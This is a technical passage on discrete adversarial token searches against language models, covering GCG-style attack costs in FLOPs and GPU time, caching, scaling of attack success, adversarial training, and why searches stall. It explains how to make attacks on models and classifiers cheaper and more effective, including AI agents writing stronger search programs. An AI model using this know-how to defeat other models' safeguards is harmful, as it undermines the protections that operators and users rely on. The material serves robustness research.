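Passes through different models are not comparable, so researchers convert them to FLOPs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A language model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter (a number learned in training) for each token it reads. A forward pass therefore takes about 2ND FLOPs for N parameters and D tokens, and a backward pass takes about twice as many. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) and *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) both use these approximations.

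For a model with 8 billion parameters and an input of 100 tokens, 20 of them free, the sums are as follows.

| Work | Equivalent forward passes | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| One exact check | 1 | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| One gradient | 3 | 4.8 × 10¹² |
| One step with 512 checks | 515 | 8.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 500 steps | 257,500 | 4.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Checking all single swaps once | 999,980 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Checking every neighbour of a single text would thus take four times as much computation as the whole 500-step search. The total for the search agrees with the limit of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs that Ben-Tov and Sharif set in their comparison of methods, and which they describe as roughly one original GCG run on their models. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10.5 trillion tokens would take 5 × 10²³ FLOPs, more than a million times as many as the search. Howe and colleagues estimate that the larger Qwen2.5 models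 each trained on about that many tokens.

The gradient accounts for only 0.6% of the computation in each step. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, rating all 50,000 tokens at 20 positions takes about 8 billion FLOPs, or 0.5% of one forward pass. The estimate for the gradient is probably too high, because the usual figure for a backward pass includes gradients for the model's weights, which only training needs. A program that skips them can roughly halve the computation in the backward pass.

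A large reduction in computation therefore has to come from the checks. Ehghaghi and colleagues used 128 checks per step and counted the gradient as three forward passes. Counting it as two or four changed the computation per step by only about 1% for large models. Ciosek and colleagues got a speed-up of 1.5 to 3 times from predicted gradients. Removing the gradient entirely would make a step 1.5 times as fast only if the step made about six checks, so differences other than the number of passes probably account for most of the gain.

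The gradient is a larger share of the cost in a method like ARCA, which averages 32 gradients at each step. Those gradients cost as much as 96 forward passes, so with ARCA's usual 32 checks they make up three quarters of the step's cost. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran ARCA with 512 checks, which reduces the gradients' share to 16%.

When one text has to work for many examples, each check takes one forward pass per example, so even a search on a small model can take a lot of computation. With the 720 film reviews that AutoPrompt uses per step, checking 100 candidates takes 72,000 passes. RoBERTa has only 355 million parameters, but the step takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs if a review and its prompt come to 30 tokens. That is nearly twice as much as the GCG step in the table, which runs on a model more than 20 times the size.

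### From FLOPs to hours

FLOPs are suitable for comparing methods because they do not depend on the hardware or on how well someone wrote the program. Someone planning a search also needs to know how long it will take, which depends heavily on both. The times below are all for GCG with 512 checks per step on one graphics processor (GPU), and come from Zhao and colleagues, Ben-Tov and Sharif, and *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025).

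| Model | GPU | Seconds per step | Minutes for 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | A100, 80 GB | 9.2 | 77 |
| Vicuna-7B | A100, 80 GB | 4.8 | 40 |
| Gemma 3 12B, common implementation | A6000, 48 GB | 17.9 | 149 |
| Gemma 3 12B, newer implementation | A6000, 48 GB | 7.2 | 60 |
| Llama 3, with reuse of the fixed beginning | H100, 80 GB | 1.3 | 11 |

The two Gemma runs used the same algorithm and settings and reached nearly the same average loss, 0.63 and 0.60. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute the difference in speed to an accumulation of engineering improvements. For example, the slower program repeatedly cleared the GPU's memory cache while dividing the candidates into batches. A difference in running time between two methods can therefore easily come from how they were programmed.

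On the same GPU and with similar code, FLOPs predict time fairly well. Zhao and colleagues measured 1.9 times as many FLOPs per step for Llama 2 as for Vicuna, and each step took 1.9 times as long. The two models are the same size, so the difference probably comes from input length. But when they added probe sampling to the search on Llama 2, FLOPs fell by a factor of five and time by a factor of only 3.5. A FLOP count leaves out some of the time spent running the second model and ranking the candidates.

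The scorer also affects how long a search takes. GCG usually scores a fixed answer, and one forward pass gives the probabilities of all its tokens. If the score depends on text the model generates, that text has to be produced one token at a time. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, a version of GCG that does this took between 2.6 and 13.2 seconds per step, depending mostly on the generated text.

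These times are for a single run, but a user often has to try several settings. For their sentiment prompts, Shin and colleagues tried every combination of two shortlist sizes, three numbers of label words and four numbers of free tokens. The 24 combinations took two days on eight GPUs in 2020, an average of 16 GPU-hours per combination.

### Fitting the candidates into memory

A GPU is fastest when it processes many candidates at once, but they have to fit in its memory together with the model. At two bytes per parameter, a 12-billion-parameter model takes up 24 GB, which is half the memory of the A6000.

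The model's output can fill the other half of the memory. For every token it reads, a language model produces one number for each token in the vocabulary. With 512 candidates of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.6 billion numbers, or 5 GB. With a vocabulary of 256,000, about the size of Gemma's, the output takes 26 GB and no longer fits. A program can avoid most of this by computing the output only at the positions that affect the score. If the score depends on a 20-token answer, that is a fifth of the positions.

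Programs also split the 512 candidates into smaller batches. This doesn't change the number of FLOPs, but very small batches leave much of the GPU idle. Both implementations in the Gemma comparison used the largest batch that fitted.

The backward pass needs more memory per text than a forward pass, because the program must store each layer's results until the reverse computation reaches that layer. GCG computes the gradient for only one text at a time, so this is rarely a problem. A search that averages gradients over hundreds of examples may have to process them in groups and add up the gradients.

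### Why the end of a text is cheaper to change

In most current language models, the computation for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If all the candidates begin with the same fixed text, the program can process that text once, store the results and reuse them for every candidate it scores. This is called prefix caching or key-value caching.

Suppose the 100-token input consists of 60 fixed tokens, the 20 free tokens, and a 20-token answer whose probability the search is meant to increase, in that order. If the model's computations for the 60 fixed tokens are stored, each check has to process only the other 40, and the 500-step search takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs instead of 4.1 × 10¹⁷. If the free tokens come first, every swap at the first position changes what the model computes for all 100 tokens, so there is no fixed beginning to reuse.

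Howe and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched for tokens to place at the start of a text instead of the end. The search took so much more computation that they ran it with only one random seed.

A program could save more by also reusing the computation for the free tokens before the swap. In the example, an average check would process 30.5 tokens instead of 40. But candidates with swaps at different positions would need different amounts of new computation, which makes them harder to process in one batch. None of these savings apply to BERT and RoBERTa, because their attention runs in both directions and changing one token affects the computation for every token.

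Continuation searches benefit the most from reusing earlier computation, because each new candidate needs computation only for its last token and for any fixed text that follows. They also make few checks. Howe and colleagues ran BEAST with a beam of seven, seven next tokens for each text and a final length of 25 tokens. That comes to at most 1,225 checks, compared with 1,280 for ten GCG steps at 128 checks each.

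### How success grows with computation

Howe and colleagues measured how additional computation affects the results of a search. They trained classifiers of many sizes on six tasks, including detecting spam and classifying film reviews, and used GCG to find ten tokens that would change the classifier's label when added to the end of a text. The classifiers came from two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion).

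The success rate rose smoothly with computation. To describe the trend, they fitted straight lines of the form

log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a · log₁₀ C + b,

where p is the success rate, C is the computation spent, and a and b depend on the model and the task. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. If a were 0.5, four times as much computation would double the odds. This would raise a success rate of 10% to 18% and one of 50% to 67%, but one of 90% only to 95%.

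The formula is useful for planning, but extending it far beyond the measurements is risky. A line with a positive slope implies that enough computation will always bring success close to 100%, but the search by He and Glass levelled off at about 60% on one dialogue model, even though a suitable input always existed.

Larger classifiers were not reliably harder to mislead. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it did better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference. GCG generally needed more steps to reach the same success rate against larger Pythia models, but about the same number against Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Attacks on larger models always took more FLOPs,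 because each pass through a larger model requires more.

Ehghaghi and colleagues found a similar pattern in chat models, using GCG with at most ten steps per case. To succeed in half of the cases, the search took an average of 20 trillion FLOPs on the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 174 trillion on the 3-billion model and 400 trillion on the 7-billion model. From the smallest model to the largest, computation grew twentyfold and the number of parameters fourteenfold, so model size explains most of the increase. Per billion parameters, the search took 40, 58 and 57 trillion FLOPs, so the whole increase between the two larger models came from each pass taking more computation.

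How a model was trained can affect the computation a search needs more than the model's size does. In the same study, reaching a 50% success rate took between 59 and 521 trillion FLOPs on three versions of one 8-billion-parameter model that had gone through different stages of training. On a fourth version, the search did not reach 50% within ten steps. A step takes about the same computation on all four versions, so the differences come from how many steps the search needed. Ten steps is a very short search, and the ranking could change in a search of 500 steps.

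### When the defender pays for the search

In adversarial training, a developer runs a search against a model, adds the resulting texts to the training data with their correct labels, and repeats as the model improves. The developer needs thousands of texts and has to keep replacing them, so a long search for each text is less practical than when testing a finished model on a few texts.

Ebrahimi and colleagues used a search in training that took far less computation than the one they used in testing. They had 120,000 news articles, set aside a tenth of them, and trained on the rest for up to 25 rounds. In each training article they changed 20% of the characters, choosing all the changes from a single backward pass. For a 200-character article, a beam of ten would have needed about 400 forward and 400 backward passes to make those 40 changes. Over the whole of training, the beam would have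 needed about a billion passes in each direction, compared with 2.7 million for their method. They also left out insertions and deletions, which take longer to generate.

This training only lowered the full beam search's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. The weaker search used in training may be the main reason the rate stayed this high, as Ebrahimi and colleagues think, but they did not train a classifier on texts from the beam search, so the size of the effect is unknown. Training on texts from the weaker search still helped more than training on random character changes, which left the success rate at 95.63%, or on small changes to the embeddings, which left it at 87.43%. The classifier trained on texts from the weaker search also made slightly fewer mistakes on ordinary articles, 7.65% instead of 8.27%.

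In each round, Howe and colleagues ran GCG on 200 texts, for 8 steps in the first rounds and up to 64 in the last, and then trained the classifier on 1,000 examples. If the texts are of similar length, the search used about 70 times as much computation as the training at the start and about 560 times as much by the end. On several tasks, the success rate of GCG fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and later to below 5%. The improvement also held against searches twice as long as any used in training.

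The searcher still had an advantage. For a model of a given size, when the developer doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, the searcher could keep the same success rate by less than doubling their own computation. The advantage shrank as models got larger, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could eventually reverse, though the trend would have to continue well beyond the sizes they tested.

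Training can use less computation if it changes embeddings instead of searching for tokens. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) compared this approach with R2D2, which trains on texts found by GCG. They count 128.5 times as many passes for one R2D2 example as for one of theirs, and 299 times as many for the whole training. The first figure is what five GCG steps (2,570 passes) and ten embedding steps (20 passes) would give, with forward and backward passes counted equally. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, the ratio falls to about 86.

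Models trained in this way became much harder to mislead with GCG, but Xhonneux and colleagues tested them on only 40 cases because GCG required so much computation. With 40 cases, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

Later results are less encouraging. *SecPO* (2026) tried six versions of embedding-based training on Llama-3.1-8B. Attacks then succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after ordinary training on a fixed set of texts. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) trained classifiers to judge whether two passwords match, and compared ways of protecting them against ten added tokens. GCG still succeeded in 88% of cases after training on changes to the model's internal vectors, or 52% with the paper's own variant. R2D2 gave the best protection. The inputs were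 only 12 to 20 tokens long, so the added tokens made up a large part of the text. The methods that need less computation may do better on longer inputs.

Training on the results of a search, even one that takes a lot of computation, protects a model mainly against the kind of text the search produces. Howe and colleagues trained their classifiers on tokens added at the end of the text, where prefix caching reduces the computation the search needs. The larger models were also better protected when the tokens appeared nine tenths of the way through the text. Training did not reliably protect models of any size when the tokens came at the beginning.

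## Why a search stalls, and how to tell

A search has stalled when further steps no longer raise its score. There may be no higher-scoring text to find. A single swap may still raise the score, but the shortlist or the random sample keeps missing it. Or the text may be a true local optimum, where the score rises only if several tokens change together. The score stays flat in all three cases, but a different test identifies each one.

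| Cause of the stall | Test | Exact checks in the standard case |
|---|---|---|
| No better text exists | Run the same search where a good text is already known | As many as an ordinary search |
| The search missed a better neighbour | Check every single swap | 999,980 |
| Several tokens must change together | Check every pair of swaps | About 4.7 × 10¹¹ |

### Does a better text exist?

Counting can sometimes show that a search has almost no chance of succeeding. A model that always writes its most likely next token gives one output for each input, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20 free tokens can produce at most 50,000²⁰ different outputs. There are 50,000³⁰ strings of 30 tokens, so at most one in 10⁴⁷ is reachable, and a search for a text that forces a randomly chosen one will almost certainly fail. If the string is shorter than the free text, counting can't show whether a suitable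 text exists.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for prompts that have to work for many questions. For some sets of questions, no transformer can be made to give every possible set of answers by changing only the text of a prompt of limited length. Prompts made of optimised vectors can avoid this limit, since earlier work showed that they can make suitable transformers memorise any finite set of answers.

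Yu and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a good enough prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. Running the model is enough to check a proposed prompt, but no known method can find one, or show that none exists, in reasonable time for every model and task. The proof constructs a transformer for which a working prompt exists exactly when a given logic puzzle has a solution. Trained models may be much easier to search than this kind of transformer, so the theorem doesn't explain why a particular search stalls.

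When only one token is free, a program can score the whole vocabulary and be certain of finding the best token. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) does this with models that rate answers to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. For answers of two or three tokens, the study used GCG, which does not guarantee finding the best answer.

For longer texts, the practical test is to give the search a target that a known text already reaches, as He and Glass did with real replies from a dialogue model. If the search misses that target, the search is at fault. The same test works for a neuron's activation, even though nobody knows the maximum. If any ordinary passage of the same length activates the neuron more strongly than the search's result does, the search stopped too early.

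Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, instead estimate how much a search has left to find. They build prompts from short phrases that each change the model's behaviour, and collect the phrases from several sources. If new samples keep turning up the same phrases, few remain undiscovered. Their estimate of the total number is

N = S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)),

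where S is the number of different phrases found, f₁ the number found once and f₂ the number found twice. With 40 phrases, ten of them found once and five found twice, N is 47.5, so about eight are missing. A fitted curve then estimates how much those would add to the score, and midway through a search these predictions were off by about 5%. The estimate covers only phrases that the same sources could supply. It would be no use for raw token sequences, because random searches practically never find the same sequence twice.

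### Checking every single swap

If the program checks all 999,980 single-token swaps and none raises the score, the text is a local optimum. If one does and it was on the gradient shortlist, the search probably sampled too few swaps from that list. If it ranked far down by gradient, the gradient probably estimated its effect badly.

A full check takes four times as much computation as a 500-step search, so on a large model it makes sense only at the end of a run. On a small classifier with 100 million parameters, a full check of a 50-token text takes about 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or a few minutes on one GPU.

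Checking a random sample of neighbours is a poor substitute for checking them all. If 3,000 random swaps bring no improvement, probably fewer than 0.1% of all swaps would improve the score, but 0.1% of the neighbourhood is still 1,000 swaps. Checking all 49,999 alternatives at one position at least shows whether any swap there would improve the score.

The result also depends on which changes the program can try. If no replacement improves a text, inserting or deleting a token still might.

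### Why pairs cost so much

When no single swap helps, the next step is to try two at once. Twenty positions form 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs. Each pair has 49,999² (about 2.5 billion) combinations of new tokens, which makes about 4.7 × 10¹¹ pairs of swaps. At the speed Zhao and colleagues measured for GCG on Llama-2-7B, testing all the single swaps would take five hours, and testing all the pairs would take 270 years. Changing three tokens at once gives 1.4 × 10¹⁷ possibilities.

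Gradient shortlists reduce the number of pairs to check. With 256 tokens per position there are 12.5 million pairs, and with 20 tokens there are 76,000, about as many checks as 150 steps of GCG. But a shortlist holds tokens that look good on their own. A search stuck on "not bad" has to change both words to reach "very good", because "very bad" and "not good" each score lower. The shortlist is most likely to leave out the pairs that this test is meant to find.

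A tester who knows a better text of the same length can use a much faster check. The program copies tokens from the better text into the stalled one, first singly and then in pairs, which takes at most 20 + 190 = 210 checks for a 20-token text. If each token copied alone lowers the score but some pair raises it, those two tokens have to change together. This tests only substitutions from one particular text into another, but it might be enough to explain a stall.

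Trying combinations is also practical when each word has only a few permitted replacements. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, used the gradient to pick five words at a time and tried combinations of their possible replacements. They compared this with a greedy search that replaced one word at a time, chosen by exact score. Both methods could replace up to 20% of the words.

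| Texts | Label changed, one word at a time | Label changed, five words at a time |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Emails | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The classifier randomly switched off 5% of its units even during testing, which made its scores noisy. Lei and colleagues think this partly explains the gap, because the effect of one replacement was hard to tell from noise and the effect of five was easier to see. If so, the gap is weaker evidence than it seems that words often have to change together.

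### When greedy search has a guarantee

Greedy search is certain to reach a fixed share of the best possible gain if the score meets the two conditions mentioned earlier: it is submodular, and it is monotone, meaning that no change lowers it. If f(S) is the score after making a set S of changes, submodular means that

f(S ∪ {c}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {c}) − f(T), whenever T contains S but not c.

When the search may make at most m changes, that share is at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%. To see why, suppose the current score is G below the best score that m changes can reach. Adding all m changes from the best set would close the gap. Because the score is submodular, their separate gains add up to at least G, so at least one of them gains G/m or more, and the greedy choice gains at least as much. Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/m of the gap, and m steps leave at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ, which is always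 less than 1/e, or 37%. With four changes, at most 0.75⁴ = 32% of the gap remains. The argument assumes that the search checks every possible change exactly, which a search with a shortlist doesn't do.

For text classifiers, Lei and colleagues define f(S) as the best score that can be reached by replacing words at a set of positions S. This f is always monotone, because any word can be left unchanged. They proved that it is also submodular for two simplified types of classifier.

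The first is a convolutional network, which compares short windows of words with learned patterns and keeps the strongest match for each pattern. The windows must not overlap, each strongest match must either count in favour of the target label or have no effect, and the search may use only replacements that don't weaken any match. Gains diminish because improving a second window's match with a pattern adds nothing unless it becomes stronger than the first window's match.

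The other is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates an internal state. The theorem applies only if the state is a single number, the weights are positive, and the update function rises more and more slowly. The recurrent network in the paper's experiments had a state of 512 numbers, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Both theorems also leave out the last step of an ordinary classifier, which turns a raw number into a probability and can break submodularity on its own. Suppose two swaps each raise the raw number by 2, from −4 to −2 and then to 0. The probability goes from 0.02 to 0.12 to 0.50, so the second swap adds almost four times as much as the first. Greedy search would still find the best text here because the raw gains add up, so a score that fails the conditions may still be easy to search.

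Transformers also break the condition in the raw number. In a transformer, how much one token influences another depends on both tokens, so a new word can strengthen or weaken the effect of words already there. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a version of BERT trained on film reviews. Replacing one word raised the probability of the label "negative" by 2.92 millionths. After another word had changed, the same replacement raised it by 4.77 millionths.

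The final step can't explain this difference. At such low probabilities, equal rises in the raw number multiply the probability by equal factors, but here the probability rose by 12% in one case and 18% in the other. This one counterexample shows that submodularity fails, but not how often or how badly.

Spangher and colleagues measured how far the score for their phrase-based prompts departed from submodularity. The score was neither monotone nor submodular, but combining phrases rarely raised it by more than the sum of their separate gains, so they consider it close to submodular. This may not carry over to token search, for two reasons. They measured only a sample of phrase pairs, so they could have missed rare pairs that interact strongly. They had also discarded every phrase that didn't help on average when added to a prompt, which probably removed many phrases that work only in combination.

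Another reason the 63% guarantee doesn't fit token search well is that it applies to searches that add changes up to a limit. In token search, all 20 free positions always hold a token, and later swaps overwrite earlier ones. Liu and colleagues analyse a search that can make a replacement, undo it or exchange it for another. If the score is submodular, any local optimum of this search scores at least half as high as the best text, provided at least one word has more than two possible replacements. For other scores, their bound weakens as interactions grow stronger. With arbitrary tokens and a transformer, the bound may be too weak to be useful.

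### When a local optimum is many steps away

A search can also look stalled while its score is still rising very slowly. The complexity class PLS (polynomial local search) covers problems where a program can quickly score any solution and look through all its neighbours. For some of these problems, repeatedly moving to a better neighbour can take exponentially many steps to reach a local optimum.

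One such problem is to satisfy as many conditions on pairs of true-or-false variables as possible. The search changes one variable at a time, and each step must raise the score. If there are 100 conditions and they count equally, there are 101 possible scores, so a climb can take at most 100 steps. If the conditions have different weights, the number of possible scores can grow exponentially with the number of conditions, and some climbs pass through an enormous number of them.

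Language model scores are also finely graded, so a search could in principle make a very long series of tiny improvements. Liu and colleagues prevent this by requiring each step to raise the score by at least a fixed amount. If the score is a probability and the minimum gain is 0.001, the search ends after at most 1,000 steps. The final text may not be a local optimum, however, because swaps with smaller gains could remain.

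### Forcing a model to output a random string

A search can stop far from a good text, as an experiment in *Claudini* (2026) shows. The search chooses all 15 tokens of a model's input and has to make the model output a string of 10 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Random strings have no meaning to exploit, so the task mainly tests the search. *Claudini* ran 33 published methods with 10¹⁷ FLOPs per string. An automatic tuning program then tried 100 settings for each of 25 methods, and AI agents wrote their own search programs. These are the results for held-out strings on Qwen2.5-7B, where a lower loss is better.

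| Search | Average loss | Probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 0.05% |
| Strongest published method | 4.02 | 1.8% |
| The same method after tuning | 2.45 | 8.6% |
| Best program by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 77% |
| Best program by Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 | 79% |
| Search starting from a text that contains the target | 0.04 | 96% |

The last column treats the loss as an average per token. The paper's formula sums the losses of all ten tokens, but the reported numbers are too low to be sums. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 per token, or 108 for ten, while even the weakest methods finished between 10 and 18. With a loss of 4.02 per token, the whole string has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. At 0.26 the probability is 7%, and at 0.04 it is 67%.

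The bottom row uses the known solution. The input is longer than the target string, so it can contain the target. Within eight attempts, an agent running GPT-5.5 had included the target in the starting text. The study left this program out of its main comparison because it improved the starting text rather than the search. But its result proves that 15-token texts with a very low loss exist, so the search stalled near 4.0 because it failed to find them.

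It is less clear whether the published methods missed better neighbours or reached true local optima. Tuning cut the loss from 4.02 to 2.45, so some of the shortfall came from poor settings. Even with a vocabulary of 50,000, checking every neighbour of one final text would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, more than twice the compute budget of a whole run.

The program by Claude Opus 4.6 builds on ADC, which relaxes each position into a continuous mixture of tokens and gradually sharpens it. ADC can therefore adjust all 15 positions a little at every step, while GCG changes one token at a time. The program's success fits the idea that several tokens had to change together, but relaxation alone was not enough. The published version of ADC had a loss of 8.62, worse than GCG's, and tuning lowered it only to 5.24. The agent merged two of its earlier ADC variants, changed how the program combines the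 losses of parallel runs, reduced the gradient that passes through some layers, and tried 46 more settings.

The ranking also changed from model to model. The next table compares the agent's program with the best published method on each of four other models.

| Model | Best published method | Best published method after tuning | Program by Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.41 | 3.05 | 4.49 |
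| Gemma-7B | 2.93 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.27 | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.15 | 2.01 | 0.77 |

Picking the best published method separately for each model favours those methods, since nobody would know in advance which one to use. Even allowing for this, the agent's program did worse on Llama-2-7B than plain GCG, which had a loss of 4.15. The known solution is for Qwen2.5-7B, so losses of 3 or 4 on Llama-2-7B could be closer to the best possible.

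### Similar results from different starts

A common way to judge a stalled search is to rerun it from other starting texts. Wallace and colleagues did this when searching for a few words to put in front of any text. Every random start ended with a similar loss, and they concluded that several effective texts exist. *SAGE* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier studies that there are many good local optima among written prompts.

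Similar scores from different starts don't prove that the search has come close to the best possible score. It may have done so for the classifiers Wallace and colleagues tested, where a single added word could bring accuracy close to zero. But a search can reach many different local optima that are all equally mediocre, or miss the same kinds of swap from every start. Adding more starts did not get He and Glass past about 60% on one of their dialogue models.

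Different results are more informative. If one start ends much higher than the others, the lower runs clearly stopped too early.

### When vectors succeed and tokens fail

A token search can also be compared with a search that may use any vectors, not just the embeddings of real tokens. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, ran both searches with the same goal of making small language models answer English prompts in German.

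Akar found a direction in the models' internal state that separates German from English text. Akar then added this direction at a chosen strength and recorded the resulting target state at a few fixed positions just before the answer. GCG searched for 20 tokens that would produce the target state when placed after the prompt. A second search optimised 20 vectors for the same purpose. The table gives the share of 30 prompts that the model answered in German.

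| Model | Strength | Tokens | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.0 | 53.3% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0 | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0 | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.0 | 96.7% | 70.0% |

At a strength of 1.0, vectors did better on both models, though the gap on Qwen3-1.7B was only four prompts and could be chance. At 2.0, they did worse on Qwen3-1.7B because they often led to empty answers. Akar suspects that such a strong target pushed the model's state to extreme values.

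Akar attributes the tokens' shortfall to the restriction to a fixed vocabulary. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether GCG missed a 20-token text that can produce the target state or no such text exists. Replacing each vector with its nearest token gave no German answers, which shows only that this one text fails.

Comparing a token search with a search over vectors is more useful when the vector search fails. Every sequence of token embeddings is also a sequence of vectors, so the best vectors must match the target at least as well as the best tokens do. If a thorough search over vectors can't reach the target, tokens probably can't either, but a successful vector search doesn't show whether tokens can reach it.

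The search also did not optimise the share of German answers. Texts that make these models answer in German surely exist, and "Please answer in German" is an obvious candidate. Akar tried it as a starting text at a strength of 2.0, but the results were no better than those from a row of x's. The instruction may produce German answers through an internal state different from the target.

In another test, one text had to work for many prompts, and GPT-5.5 rewrote it halfway through the search. The share of new prompts answered in German rose from 73.3% to 96.7% on Gemma-2-2B, but the final loss hardly changed. A cleaner test would record the state that a real 20-token text produces and check whether GCG can match it, because a solution would then be known to exist.

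### What a failed search says about robustness

A failed search shows only that a particular method didn't find a suitable text within its budget, not that the model is robust. Someone who tested Qwen2.5-7B only with published methods might have concluded that 15 tokens can't force it to output a random string, even though texts that do so existed. If a search finds such a text, anyone can confirm that it works with one forward pass.

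The exception is a test with so few permitted texts that the program can check them all. If each of 20 words has ten possible replacements and at most two words may change, there are 200 + 19,000 = 19,200 altered texts. If none of them changes the label, the classifier is robust to those changes on that text. When any token is allowed, checking every text is impractical beyond two or three positions.

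A failed search can still be evidence that no suitable text exists, if the tester knows how often the search succeeds when one does. Suppose the tester initially thinks a suitable text is as likely to exist as not. If the search finds 90% of known suitable texts, a failure lowers the probability that one exists from 50% to 9%. If it finds 60%, the probability falls only to 29%.

This calculation assumes that the known solutions are as hard to find as the unknown one. He and Glass's success with real replies, for instance, is weak evidence of how well the same search would find inputs for random strings.

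## Ways out of a poor local optimum, compared at equal computation

A greedy search stuck at a poor local optimum can escape by starting from another text, changing several tokens at once, accepting a lower score for a while, choosing candidates without the gradient, or replacing tokens with continuous mixtures for part of the search. Each method uses computation that could have gone into ordinary greedy steps, so a fair test gives every method the same number of FLOPs.

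In the nine-text example from the section on beams, greedy search stops at aa, which scores 5, although bb scores 9. Reaching bb from aa means passing through ab, which scores 3, or ba, which scores 2. The other two neighbours, ac and ca, score 4.5 and 4.4 but don't lead to bb.

### Starting again

The simplest remedy is to rerun the loop from a new random text and keep the best result. Greedy search reaches bb from five of the nine texts, so at least one of three random starts reaches it 91% of the time.

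Restarts look less attractive when the budget is fixed, because all the runs must share the same total number of steps. Suppose a 500-step run finds a good text 30% of the time. Ten 50-step runs do better only if each succeeds more than 3.5% of the time. Short runs work well when searches succeed or get stuck early, but poorly when the score is still rising after hundreds of steps.

Iterated local search keeps most of the text. When the score has not risen for a set number of steps, called the patience, the program replaces a few tokens at random and runs the ordinary loop again. It keeps the result only if it scores higher than the text before the disturbance. On the nine texts, replacing one random token of aa gives ab, ac, ba or ca. Greedy search climbs from ab and ba to bb but returns from ac and ca to aa, so each disturbance has an even chance of success. The search tends to fall back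 to the same text if the program replaces too few tokens, while replacing too many discards its progress and amounts to a restart.

Confirming a stall with a patience of 50 steps also uses a tenth of the computation in a 500-step run. A much shorter wait would often disturb a search that had not yet sampled an available improvement. If 0.01% of the shortlisted swaps are improvements, 50 samples of 512 swaps miss them all about 8% of the time, compared with 60% for ten samples.

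The AI agents in *Claudini* added disturbances of this kind to their search programs once tuning had stopped helping. On the random-string task, their best program with disturbances reached an average loss of 0.37 on the strings used for development, compared with 0.12 for their best program without them. This is only weak evidence against disturbances, because the agents tried 46 further settings of the program without them and only 21 of the program with them. But it does show that a search can reach a very low loss without disturbances.

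### Changing several positions per step

A program that changes both tokens of aa at once can go directly to bb. For a 20-token sequence and a full vocabulary, there are too many pairs of changes to check, so the program has to sample them, and most samples are bad. Late in a search, nearly every random swap lowers the score, so a pair that includes a helpful swap usually includes a harmful one too.

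One way to escape a poor local optimum is to make large changes early and small ones later. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a random search that starts by replacing blocks of four neighbouring tokens and shortens the blocks as it runs. It checks 128 candidates per step and replaces the whole text after 50 steps without improvement.

GASLITE, the method for search engines that averages gradients over altered texts, also changes several positions per step, but it does so to compute fewer gradients. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's settings, it makes seven swaps for each averaged gradient and checks 256 candidates for each swap. It chooses the swaps one at a time by exact score, so it has no special ability to find two swaps that help only together. With ten gradients per average, the gradients make up less than 2% of the step's computation, so reusing them saves little unless the program would otherwise compute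 a new average for every swap.

### Accepting some worse texts

Simulated annealing lets the search move to a worse text with a probability that depends on how much worse it is. The usual rule accepts a fall of Δ in the score with probability

exp(−Δ/T),

where T is called the temperature. At a high temperature the search wanders almost freely, and near zero it accepts only improvements. The program starts high and lowers T as the search goes on. GCG also accepts worse texts, but only when its sample contains nothing better, and however large the fall.

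The table shows the chance of accepting each move away from aa, once the program has proposed it.

| Move from aa to | Fall in score | Accepted at T = 1 | Accepted at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ac | 0.5 | 61% | 78% |
| ca | 0.6 | 55% | 74% |
| ab | 2 | 14% | 37% |
| ba | 3 | 5% | 22% |

The search is more likely to accept the two moves that do not lead to bb. Raising the temperature makes the useful moves more likely, but it also makes the search more likely to leave bb after finding it. The program therefore has to store the best text found so far.

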